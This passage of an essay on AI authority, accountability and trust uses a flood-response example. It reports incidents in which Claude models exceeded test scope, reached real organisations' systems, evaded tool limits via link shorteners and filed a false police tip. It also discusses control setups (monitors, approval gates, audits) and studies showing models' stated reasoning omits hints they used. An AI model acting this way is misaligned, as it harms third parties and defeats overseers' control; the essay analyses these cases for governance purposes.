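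This works only if the insurer can estimate the risk. If the chance of a $10 billion accident might be anywhere from 0.1 to 10 percent, a fair premium might be anywhere from $10 million to $1 billion. The insurer could also face $100 billion in claims at once if ten authorities depend on the same faulty model. US law has dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power since 1957. Operators must carry insurance, but the law also caps their liability, so the public remains exposed to the largest losses.

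Doctors and lawyers have a fiduciary duty to put the interests of their patients and clients first. Schneier proposes extending this duty to the companies that control AI, rather than to the systems themselves. A company whose assistant recommended a flight at twice the price to please a sponsor would then be breaking the law. To prove a breach in court, investigators would have to see the assistant's hidden instructions or test it at scale, as Maier and colleagues did.

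Fiduciary duties fit a personal assistant better than a public system. When two districts need the last bus, a flood-response system cannot put both first. The authority needs a public rule about who has priority, and the supplier should have a duty to follow it.

Schneier also calls for public AI models, built by universities, non-profit groups or governments and politically accountable to the public instead of to the market. Such a model would have no advertisers or shareholders to satisfy, but politicians could control it more easily. A minister facing an election, for example, might want it to play down a flood warning. Many countries protect their statistical offices from ministers for a similar reason, and a public model would need comparable independence. Public ownership also wouldn't prevent sycophancy if the developers still trained the model on users' approval.

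Another remedy is to separate advice from sales. Labels may not be enough, because, as *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) notes, users can fail to recognise sponsored recommendations in a chatbot's answers even when the company discloses them. A cap or ban on advertising is stronger, but in the paper's economic model it also gives the company less reason to provide a good service, because advertising helps pay for quality. US Senator Edward Markey has proposed a narrower rule that would ban chatbot advertising to minors.

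Britain made a similar tradeoff in 2013, when it stopped financial advisers from taking commission on the investments they recommended. Advisers lost a reason to push bad products, but some people with small savings could no longer afford advice. A river authority can separate advice from sales more cheaply because it already pays for its system. It can refuse to buy forecasts from a company that also sells pumps and flood barriers, and it can pay its supplier a fixed fee, so that the supplier earns the same whether or not the system recommends an evacuation.

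## Who may delegate, who checks and who answers for failure

Whether a system decides well is a separate question from whether anyone had the right to let it decide. A neighbour who is better with money than you are may not move your savings without your permission, even if you would end up richer. Similarly, a supplier with no stake in the outcome can give a river authority honest advice, but not the right to order people out of their homes.

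### Authority that serves people's own reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test of legitimate authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). An authority is normally legitimate for you if you will act better on the reasons you already have by following its directives than by deciding for yourself. For example, a shopkeeper in a flood valley already has reasons to keep her children safe and to avoid closing her shop needlessly. If she would choose rightly in 80 percent of floods on her own judgement and in 95 percent by following official orders, following the orders serves her own reasons better. Raz adds that the orders should replace her weighing of those reasons, because if she obeys only when she already agrees, she will still choose rightly only 80 percent of the time.

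The test doesn't require the authority to be human, so an AI system could in principle pass it. But the test also limits authority. Raz notes that a government with authority over most people on drug safety may have none over an expert pharmacologist, who knows better. He also holds that on some matters deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, so a system that chose better spouses than people do would still have no authority over whom they marry.

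The test is hard to apply to public decisions because they often help some people at the expense of others. Suppose the sluice gates can save a town centre only by flooding a poorer district. The people in that district do not protect their homes better by accepting the decision. Raz could answer that they also have moral reasons to carry a fair share of a common burden. But people disagree about what share is fair, and a record of accurate forecasts does not entitle a system to decide.

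Democratic theorists object that even good results don't confer a right to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund answers experts who would rule with "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Many democrats hold that citizens should have a say in the rules behind a decision, hear the reasons for it in public and be able to appeal. When citizens disagree about what burden is fair, making one side's answer law without a vote treats the others as subordinates, even if the answer is right.

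Because there is no time to vote during a flood, democracies pass statutes in advance that give named officials emergency powers, limit those powers in time and place, and let courts and parliament review their use afterwards. A legislature could let these officials use an AI system on the same terms. The officials can't hand their powers to an AI system on their own authority, since under an old legal principle someone who holds a delegated power may not pass it on without permission.

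Formal permission may not be enough to earn trust. In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people are formed by their relationships. They point out that an organisation can satisfy a list of ethical principles without changing who holds power, and that people who have experienced surveillance or discrimination may reasonably distrust a system that complies with every rule. They want developers to work with communities over the long term and to document whom they consulted and how they used the answers.

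### The dispute over handing power to AI

In November 2026, AI company leaders publicly disagreed about how far such delegation should go. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Their argument resembles Raz's. They think that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to hand over authority becomes irrational or even unethical. Proponents compare this with driving, which they say people should do less once driverless cars are safer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February that society will want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He has also said that people will want to stay in charge of many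 things even if they make worse decisions.

Critics think delegating to AI could gradually lead people to give up free will. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," wrote Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future, though neither man named Anthropic.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he compared the idea to autocracy, which might also decide faster but would not justify giving up self-determination. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and he accused the reporting of confusing AI that governs society with AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic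 CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building the same kind of products. Axios stands by its report.

Both sides publicly reject government by AI, so the remaining question is which tasks amount to governing. Amodei's examples are fairly easy. An evacuation is a harder case, because whoever runs it from start to finish also decides which streets get buses first. It is more useful to draw the line where an output binds people who did not choose the system and may disagree with it. By that standard, a flood system that issues orders takes part in governing, and so does a child-welfare score that triggers an investigation, even if the vendor calls it a tool.

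People could also lose control without formally handing it over. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that in five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more, because the systems that run them will be too complicated. A parliament could then keep all its powers but not know how to use them.

### Keeping a system within its limits

If a legislature authorises delegation, someone has to keep the system within the legislature's limits. Since a model has nothing to lose, DeBardeleben proposes imposing discipline through safeguards around it, an approach he calls structural trust. An institution first assesses the risk, then limits what the system can do, keeps its actions visible and reversible, and never lets the process that proposes an action be the only one to approve and audit it.

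In a flood authority, one model might draft an evacuation order while a second checks it for faults. A gate would let routine notices through but hold any order that moves people until the duty officer approves it. The program that sends orders could do nothing else. A monitor would track the evacuation as it happened, and an auditor would later review the whole season's record, because a system's authority can grow in small steps that could each look reasonable on their own. The system might first warn one street, then a whole district, then start to redirect ambulances.

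DeBardeleben concedes that most of this is ordinary operations safety. But he argues that when a system chooses its own actions, these controls are how an organisation exercises its responsibility before an action takes effect. He also thinks a less capable model with narrow permissions may be safer than a more capable one with direct access and sparse logs.

Limits on AI models have failed in practice because of how people set them up. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Britain's AI Security Institute asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was its practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent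 cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other incidents, in which the model's instructions described a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected the model to the internet, and it got into other organisations' systems. Operators who want to keep a model offline therefore need to remove its internet access as well as describe the simulation as offline.

The same incidents show that logs need to be searched thoroughly as well as kept. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four break-ins. It missed a set of transcripts, and found the fourth break-in, from January, only in August while collecting material for an outside evaluator. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed without finding any other case as serious.

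Using Claude to look for Claude's misconduct is the kind of arrangement DeBardeleben warns about, because a reviewer may share the blind spots of the model it reviews. But people could not have done the work alone, since reading 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each would take one person about 87 working years. A sensible compromise is for people to reread a random sample and plant known incidents in the logs to show how many the AI reviewer misses.

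### A checker outside the company

A second model adds little protection if it receives the same false information as the first. If both rely on the same broken gauge, the second will approve the dangerous order that the first drafted. The authority should therefore give the second model a separate set of gauges.

Someone also needs to check a company's claims about its own systems. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic wrote that evaluators need expertise and independence, so they should hold no equity in the company. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as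 fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, mainly because AI was doing more of the research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times as fast. If models help build their successors at this pace, people have less time to catch faults before the next generation arrives.

METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

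The review was still worth having, because METR has contradicted the company in public. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Without an outside reader, the public would have had only the more reassuring public version of Anthropic's August report, which put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version added that a factor above 2 was plausible, and METR calculated from one of its indicators that the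 figure was 1.97.

METR's right to disclose redactions makes it harder for a developer to interfere silently with a report. Suppose a public body thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a developer has a serious problem, and a good checker would report a problem 80 percent of the time if there is one and 5 percent of the time if there isn't. A clean report then lowers the chance of a problem to 5 percent. If the developer could silently turn half of all reports of a problem into clean ones, a clean report would lower it only to about 13 percent. But both figures assume that the checker catches 80 percent of problems, and outsiders who cannot see the evidence can't tell whether METR would.

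Britain's Parliament ran into that limit when the Commons business committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted report and the company refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day. Byrne (2026) argued that the need to keep material from competitors does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee that would receive it in confidence, and he asked for a copy by 11 December. His argument is strong, because keeping material from rivals does not require keeping it from lawmakers, although Anthropic may fear leaks.

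Other critics doubt the evaluators themselves. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, its people have close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR acknowledges the social ties, and its public disagreements with Anthropic suggest that those ties have not silenced it. But Gyges is right that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority. This weakens Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

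Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that auditing makes sense when there are settled methods, as in accounting, but that nobody has settled how to measure the risk of people losing control of AI. Until someone does, other researchers need to see the evidence and argue about what it means. A public body can rely on a confidential audit of, say, a system's stop control, but it should be much more careful with a confidential judgement that a system's goals are safe.

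Governments also have conflicts of interest. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, objected to Matt Clifford's plan to remain chair of ARIA while taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic. ARIA is a British public body that funds research, much of it on AI. Onwurah asked the government when a conflict becomes too serious to be resolved by having the person step aside from particular decisions.

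### Appeals that reach the rule

A checker examines the system as a whole, while contestability lets the people it affects challenge their own cases, often with facts that no auditor would look for. An Australian welfare scheme nicknamed Robodebt, which used simple arithmetic rather than AI, shows how an appeal can exist and still fail. From 2016 the government divided people's annual income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight.

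If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second, when she claimed benefits, the system counted A$1,000 of income in every fortnight. Her truthful reports of no income therefore looked like fraud, and she had to disprove the debt, often with payslips several years old. The government raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people before it abandoned the method in 2019.

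Some people appealed and won because tribunal members found that averaged income did not prove a debt. The agency did not challenge those rulings in a higher forum, where they would have become public, and it kept using the method on everyone else. Appeals protect a society only if a successful one makes somebody re-examine the rule and every other case decided under it.

EU data protection law gives people some rights to contest decisions that a machine makes alone. An agency might try to avoid such challenges by having a clerk sign each decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a score can count as the automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A system can thus have a larger share in a decision than its official role suggests. In a flood, people have to appeal before or after the order is given. For example, residents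 can challenge the priority rules at a public hearing in spring and claim compensation in autumn.

### Investigating what went wrong

Reports of failures have mostly depended on the companies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four groups of cases, in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal, briefed the White House and notified the agencies, but did not name the organisations, partly at their request.

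One of the organisations was the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, which the police called "unacceptable". Detectives who believed a false tip could pursue an innocent person long before anyone corrected it.

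An airline in the United States must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident. The board is independent of the airline, the manufacturer and the regulator that certified the aircraft. It can call on the manufacturer's engineers for help, but it writes the conclusions itself. Under international rules, such investigations aim to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame, and US law keeps the board's reports out of damages suits. This makes it easier for a pilot to admit a mistake, while courts and employers deal with blame separately.

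AI has nothing quite like this. The closest case is the Mythos 5 incident. The AI Security Institute published its own account in August, and Anthropic's analysis followed in October alongside an independent report. But the institute had run the test that went wrong, so it was partly investigating itself. In September Onwurah asked the British government what reporting rules exist for such incidents and whether they are adequate. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) raised the question of mandatory reporting, including for cases where a model deceives people or gets around its safeguards.

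The comparison with aviation is limited because a crash is hard to miss, while a false form on a website may look like spam. A duty to report failures is therefore of little use unless someone is also required to look for them. Someone must also be able to act on what investigators find. Indonesian investigators published preliminary findings about a month after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, but regulators let the model keep flying, and another crashed in Ethiopia the following March, killing 157 people.

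### A person who can answer

After an investigation, someone has to explain the decision to those it harmed and bear the consequences. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) give three reasons why this often fails with AI agents: many people each control a small part of what happened, the agent acts faster than anyone can intervene, and the law assumes that people make decisions one after another. Like DeBardeleben, they worry about talk of "rogue" agents, because calling a system "autonomous" hides the people who chose its goals and permissions.

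Naming a person in advance to answer for failures helps, but it can also produce a scapegoat. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Arizona. The NTSB found that the safety driver had been watching her phone, and that Uber had inadequate safety procedures and poor oversight of its drivers. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control.

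A duty officer who has ten minutes at night to veto an evacuation risks being blamed for a failure they had little chance to prevent. The officer should answer for whether they did the check properly. A senior official who could have refused to buy the AI system, or given the officer an hour and a colleague, should answer for the decision to use it under those conditions.

### The law in December 2026

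The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains several of these conditions. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Organisations that use such a system must assign this oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. The high-risk list includes systems that dispatch emergency services or decide who qualifies for public benefits, but news recommenders and chatbots that give moral advice are usually not on it.

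None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in the listed fields and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other safety laws already cover (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The EU has also withdrawn a proposed directive on liability for AI. A European flood authority that buys a system this winter will therefore have to write its own oversight duties into the contract.

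In the United States, Congress is still discussing bills. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) describes a draft that Anthropic had been circulating, which safety advocates called weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. A regulator can ground an aircraft while it investigates what is wrong, but a government that must first prove imminent catastrophe may not have enough evidence to block a model until the harm has happened.

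Amodei has since published five principles for legislation, which White's letter mentions. One is a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Other proposals would let the US government temporarily halt the development of advanced AI. UK Parliament's *USA* (2026) records a British MP's question about whether the foreign secretary had discussed these proposals with his American counterparts. The minister who replied on 3 December described regular contact on AI but did not say whether the foreign secretary had discussed them.

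### Oversight that people cannot perform

The AI Act is based on the assumption that people can supervise a high-risk system if they have the right tools and training. Ben Green, who studies public policy and algorithms, disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He compared 41 policies that call for human oversight with research on how people use algorithmic advice, and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Later experiments on human checking tend to support his conclusion.

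Green argues that rules requiring human oversight of algorithms can do more harm than having no such rules. A promise of human review makes a flawed system look acceptable, so an agency can adopt one the public would otherwise have rejected. It also shifts blame from the agency and its vendor to the employee who reviews the system's output. He proposes that, before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its staff can oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

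One reply is that there are reasons to involve a person besides catching errors. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list several in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), such as treating those affected with dignity, slowing a process down and keeping it going when the machine fails. A mother flagged by a child-welfare score may want to explain herself to a person, even one who is no more accurate than the software. That is a good reason to offer her a conversation, but the agency must not present it as a safety check.

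Another reply is that Green's evidence concerns individuals who review one output after another, often with little time. Structural trust relies on narrow permissions, separate evidence, automatic stops and later audits, so safety doesn't depend on one tired officer. This answers part of the criticism, but somebody still has to show that the whole arrangement catches errors. Until then, it can give the public the same false reassurance as an untested individual reviewer.

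Waiting for proof also does harm, as the driverless taxis show, so Green's test should compare the proposed arrangement with present practice, not perfection. The harder problem is that representatives can't properly approve a system when its developer withholds the evidence, as with Byrne's committee and METR's report. A river authority has more leverage than the committee because it can refuse to buy until the supplier hands over the evidence.

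## When it is justified to take an AI system's word

A shopkeeper who gets an AI system's flood warning on her phone at night can't demand evidence first, as a river authority can before buying the system. She doesn't know enough hydrology to judge the forecast, and she would need much the same knowledge to judge the engineers who vouch for it. Plato raised this difficulty when he had Socrates ask whether one man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

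### Depending on what others know

Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that a layperson can still believe an expert rationally. The shopkeeper needs no evidence about the river, only good reasons to believe that somebody else has good reasons. Hardwig also held that thinking for yourself is sometimes irrational, because a person who tried to check everything would end up with crude and untested beliefs. Scientists depend on each other in the same way. He described a physics paper with 99 authors, for which collecting the data alone took about 50 person-years. Many of them could not have said how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

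A chain of such dependence has to end with someone who has the evidence. A patient may believe a doctor who relies on a journal, but somebody must have run the trial. With an AI model, the chain can end in calculations that nobody can follow, and some philosophers deny that software recognises reasons at all. The shopkeeper then needs good reasons to think that the system usually gets such questions right.

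Hardwig also says that a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert they suspect of having a stake in the answer, lying, or covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the argument itself.

### Five kinds of evidence about experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and outside appraisals, the experts' interests, and their track records.

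Laypeople can rarely judge an expert's premises, but they can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first expert knows more, though he warns that quick, smooth replies may only show skill at debating. This evidence is very weak for language models, since they can produce a fluent rebuttal of almost any point within seconds. Users can see this by asking the same model to argue the opposite case.

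Agreement is worth something only if the experts are at least partly independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once you know the guru's opinion, a thousand followers add nothing to it. In general, if source *X* accepts a claim *H*, the extra support from source *Y* depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(Y\text{ accepts }H\mid X\text{ accepts }H,\ H\text{ true})}{P(Y\text{ accepts }H\mid X\text{ accepts }H,\ H\text{ false})}.$$

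For a blind follower the ratio is 1, and the agreement is worthless. Suppose a model answers 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the shopkeeper looks for a second opinion:

| Second source | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|
| A copy of the first model | 90% |
| A model that is right 90% of the time and shares half of the first model's errors | 94.4% |
| A neighbour who is right 80% of the time and makes independent errors | 97.3% |
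| A model that is right 90% of the time and makes independent errors | 98.8% |

The neighbour is less accurate than either model, but her agreement adds more evidence than agreement from a model that makes many of the same errors. AI models share many errors, so asking three chatbots is a poor substitute for asking one person who has looked at the river.

Credentials work for people because a person who passes a medical exam can usually do much else that doctors do. That inference is unsafe for models, because two models with similar benchmark scores can differ greatly in the quality of their work. Outside evaluators such as METR are a better substitute for credentials than benchmark scores, but the shopkeeper then has to judge the evaluator. Hardwig concedes that consulting experts about other experts extends a layperson's dependence rather than ending it.

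Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. A user can likewise find out whether a chatbot's developer sells advertising. But while a drug company's name appears on the study, a chatbot may have instructions to favour a sponsor that the user cannot see.

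Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. He argues that people can check answers to some questions they couldn't have answered themselves, because those questions become easy with time. In 2000 only specialists could work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the town will be able to look up and see. Flood forecasts can be checked this way, because by morning residents know whether their street flooded. A chatbot's legal or historical claims usually can't, since no later event reveals the answer to everybody, and moral advice is even harder to check.

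### Replacing your reasons or adding to them

If the evidence shows that a system is more reliable than the person using it, philosophers disagree about what she should do with her own reasons. Linda Zagzebski extends Joseph Raz's account of authority from action to belief. On her view, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Authority* describes it, an authority's belief replaces your other reasons rather than adding to them, which is called preemption. Zagzebski denies that this deprives people of their autonomy, because conscientious people who govern their own beliefs will see that they do better by following the authority.

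Track records make preemption attractive. If a duty officer is right about floods 80 percent of the time, a system is right 95 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, they will disagree in 23 percent of cases, and the system will be right in 19 of every 23 disagreements. If the officer followed her own judgment in a random half of them, she would be right only 87.5 percent of the time overall, rather than 95 percent.

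Critics objected to preemption before anyone applied it to AI. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) calls it a "Hobbesian approach", after Thomas Hobbes, who wanted subjects to submit to a sovereign's judgement. *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014) accepts preemption but argues that the comparison with Raz overlooks differences between authority over action and authority over belief. In a flood, for example, residents may have to follow one evacuation order even if they doubt it, because the roads will jam if everyone picks a different route, but they don't have to believe the forecast.

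Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some AI systems could be authorities in narrow fields but thinks the usual objections to preemption become stronger with AI. An authority may lack a reason that the user has, and a system's impressive record tempts users to assume that it has already considered everything. A human expert who hesitates or contradicts himself gives his weakness away, whereas an AI system may show no such sign. And a doctor who drops her own reasoning for an unexplained output has no reasoning left. (Language models do now hedge and explain themselves, so much depends on whether their hedges and explanations are any good.)

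On Lange's alternative, the total-evidence view, an AI output is one weighty reason among others. In practice, this means users defer to the system by default, except when the question lies outside the system's validated field, the system shows bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

The two views can give opposite verdicts. Suppose a flood system forecasts that Mill Street will stay dry tonight, and such forecasts are right 95 percent of the time. A resident then phones the duty officer to say that a fallen tree has blocked the culvert under the street, which no gauge can register. In past years, residents phoned in such reports before 60 percent of the floods that the system missed, but on only 2 percent of the nights when the street stayed dry. The chance of a flood is now

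$$\frac{0.05\times0.6}{0.05\times0.6+0.95\times0.02}\approx 61\%.$$

An officer who lets the forecast replace her other reasons still puts the chance of a flood at 5 percent and doesn't wake the residents, while one who weighs all the evidence expects a flood and wakes them. If the caller had reported only heavy rain, the two officers would have reached nearly the same conclusion, because the forecast already accounts for the rain.

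A defender of preemption could answer that the system was never an authority on streets with blocked culverts. This gives the right verdict only if the officer keeps paying attention to the kind of evidence that a preemptionist would have her set aside. Most of Lange's other reasons for holding back concern whether the system is an authority on the question, so a preemptionist could accept them too, and the practical disagreement is mainly about new evidence.

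The total-evidence view is weakened by the fact that people often think they know something new when they don't. Suppose the officer overrides the forecast on 100 nights. If her evidence is new on 30 of them, with the same 61 percent chance of a flood, and the chance stays at 5 percent on the other 70, it will flood on only about 22 of the 100 nights. A 22 percent chance may still be enough to justify waking one street, but not evacuating a hospital.

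Lange suggests that users can give the system their new reason and ask it to update its assessment. This works only if the system responds to evidence rather than pressure, since a sycophantic model will change its answer for a bad objection as readily as for a good one. The authority could test this in advance by giving the system irrelevant objections and checking whether its forecasts change.

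On most nights the shopkeeper has no evidence of her own, so on both views she should believe the forecast if the system qualifies as an authority. Lange thinks few current systems do. The closest are narrow tools such as medical image readers that have passed rigorous clinical validation and that clinicians can second-guess.

### What a system has to provide

Users can weigh an output sensibly only if they know something about its limits and what it is based on. In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) ask what a system must provide before a particular user is justified in relying on a particular output. They set three conditions in addition to basic accuracy, and doing well on one cannot make up for failing another.

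Their first condition is epistemic humility. The output must show where it is uncertain, unchecked or out of scope and what the user should do about it, even when the user questions it further. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American court case, two lawyers filed a document citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it said they were. A warning in the first answer would not have been enough if the later answer had left it out.

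Users also need epistemic access, which means being able to inspect the grounds for an output and challenge it. Links to sources do not guarantee this. Karnatak and colleagues cite tests of three legal research tools that linked their answers to real legal databases but still gave false or unsupported answers to between 17 and 33 percent of questions. Some of those answers cited a real case that did not support the claim. This error is harder to catch than an invented case because the lawyer has to read the judgment, not just check that it exists.

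The remaining condition is resistance to epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for giving people's knowledge too little credit because of who they are. A flood system that gave less weight to reports in poor English would fail this condition and might miss the call from Mill Street.

Treating people as less credible can also affect what they are told. IatroBench, a 2026 test of medical answers, gave five models the same clinical problems in a patient's words and in a doctor's. The models gave more complete guidance when the wording was a doctor's. In one case, a psychiatrist got detailed advice on safely reducing a dose, while a patient with the same problem got a generic referral. The test described people for whom the usual referrals had failed or were unavailable, which weakens a developer's possible defense that the models were being cautious. An automated judge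 found no harm from withheld help in 73 percent of the responses that a physician had rated harmful.

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, look further ahead, to AI agents that gather and spread knowledge with little supervision. (They work at Google, whose own models their standards would cover.) They require three properties:

- **Competence** includes telling established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and keeping up with change. An agent that learns there is a new pope should also update what it states about the Catholic Church's views.
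- **Falsifiability** means that a claim comes with a record of its evidence and states the conditions under which it would no longer hold.
- **Epistemically virtuous behaviour** means avoiding false statements, admitting limits and revising claims when the evidence changes. It concerns what the agent does, whether or not it has an inner life.

They also propose public infrastructure for tracing where information comes from, which matters most when AI selects the news.

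Both frameworks require a system, however accurate, to reveal its limits and give grounds that somebody can check. Marchal and colleagues also want an agent to look for evidence against its own claims, which Karnatak and colleagues do not require. Marchal and colleagues treat fairness between different groups' knowledge as one possible goal for society, whereas Karnatak and colleagues think no reliance is justified without it.

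Neither framework measures whether any system is good enough. They set no numerical thresholds, and neither shows that people who use a system with these properties end up with more true beliefs. The closest evidence from the field comes from AVA, a research assistant that draws on World Bank reports and that Karnatak has also studied. When AVA had about 50 reports, it declined to answer 40 to 70 percent of the time, and users took this as a sign that it wasn't very capable. With more than 4,000 reports, it declined less than 10 percent of the time, and users could take a refusal to mean that the evidence was missing. Admitting limits therefore helps people only if the system is competent enough that it rarely refuses.

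Falsifiability is easier to test. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes that every important choice should be recorded with the condition that would have reversed it. A second reader should then try to predict from the record what the system does when something changes. If the forecast for Mill Street reads "dry unless the upper gauge passes 3.2 metres", an engineer can enter 3.3 metres and see whether the forecast changes. It may not if the stated reason was invented. Lumbroso's examples come mostly from his own software projects, so it's unclear how well the method works elsewhere.

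### Whether stated confidence means anything

A system is well calibrated if about 90 percent of the claims it makes with 90 percent confidence are true. But users need more than calibration. A system that was right 82 percent of the time and gave every answer 82 percent confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but users couldn't tell from its confidence which answers to check.

Competent models are not necessarily well calibrated. Karnatak and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models that did well on ordinary medical questions did not reliably notice when none of the answers offered was right. In earlier research, models usually expressed near-certainty in words, whether or not they were accurate. This misleads even careful users, who adjust their reliance to the confidence score, and urging them to pay more attention to it makes the problem worse.

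Part of the cause may lie in how developers grade models. Adam Kalai of OpenAI and colleagues argued in 2025 that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores best. They proposed telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level *t*, and taking away *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A model with a chance *p* of being right then gains on average

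$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 90 percent, a wrong answer costs nine points, and guessing no longer pays.

AI models are usually graded on accuracy, which doesn't distinguish wrong answers from declining to answer. In OpenAI's results on a set of short factual questions, its model o4-mini got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong, and declined to answer 1 percent. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and declined 52 percent. By accuracy alone, o4-mini looks slightly better, although it gave almost three times as many false answers. Both models date from 2025, so these percentages are weak evidence about today's systems, but a buyer can still ask a vendor for all three numbers.

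### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by adding hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a model switched to the hinted answer, it had almost certainly used the hint, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39 percent.

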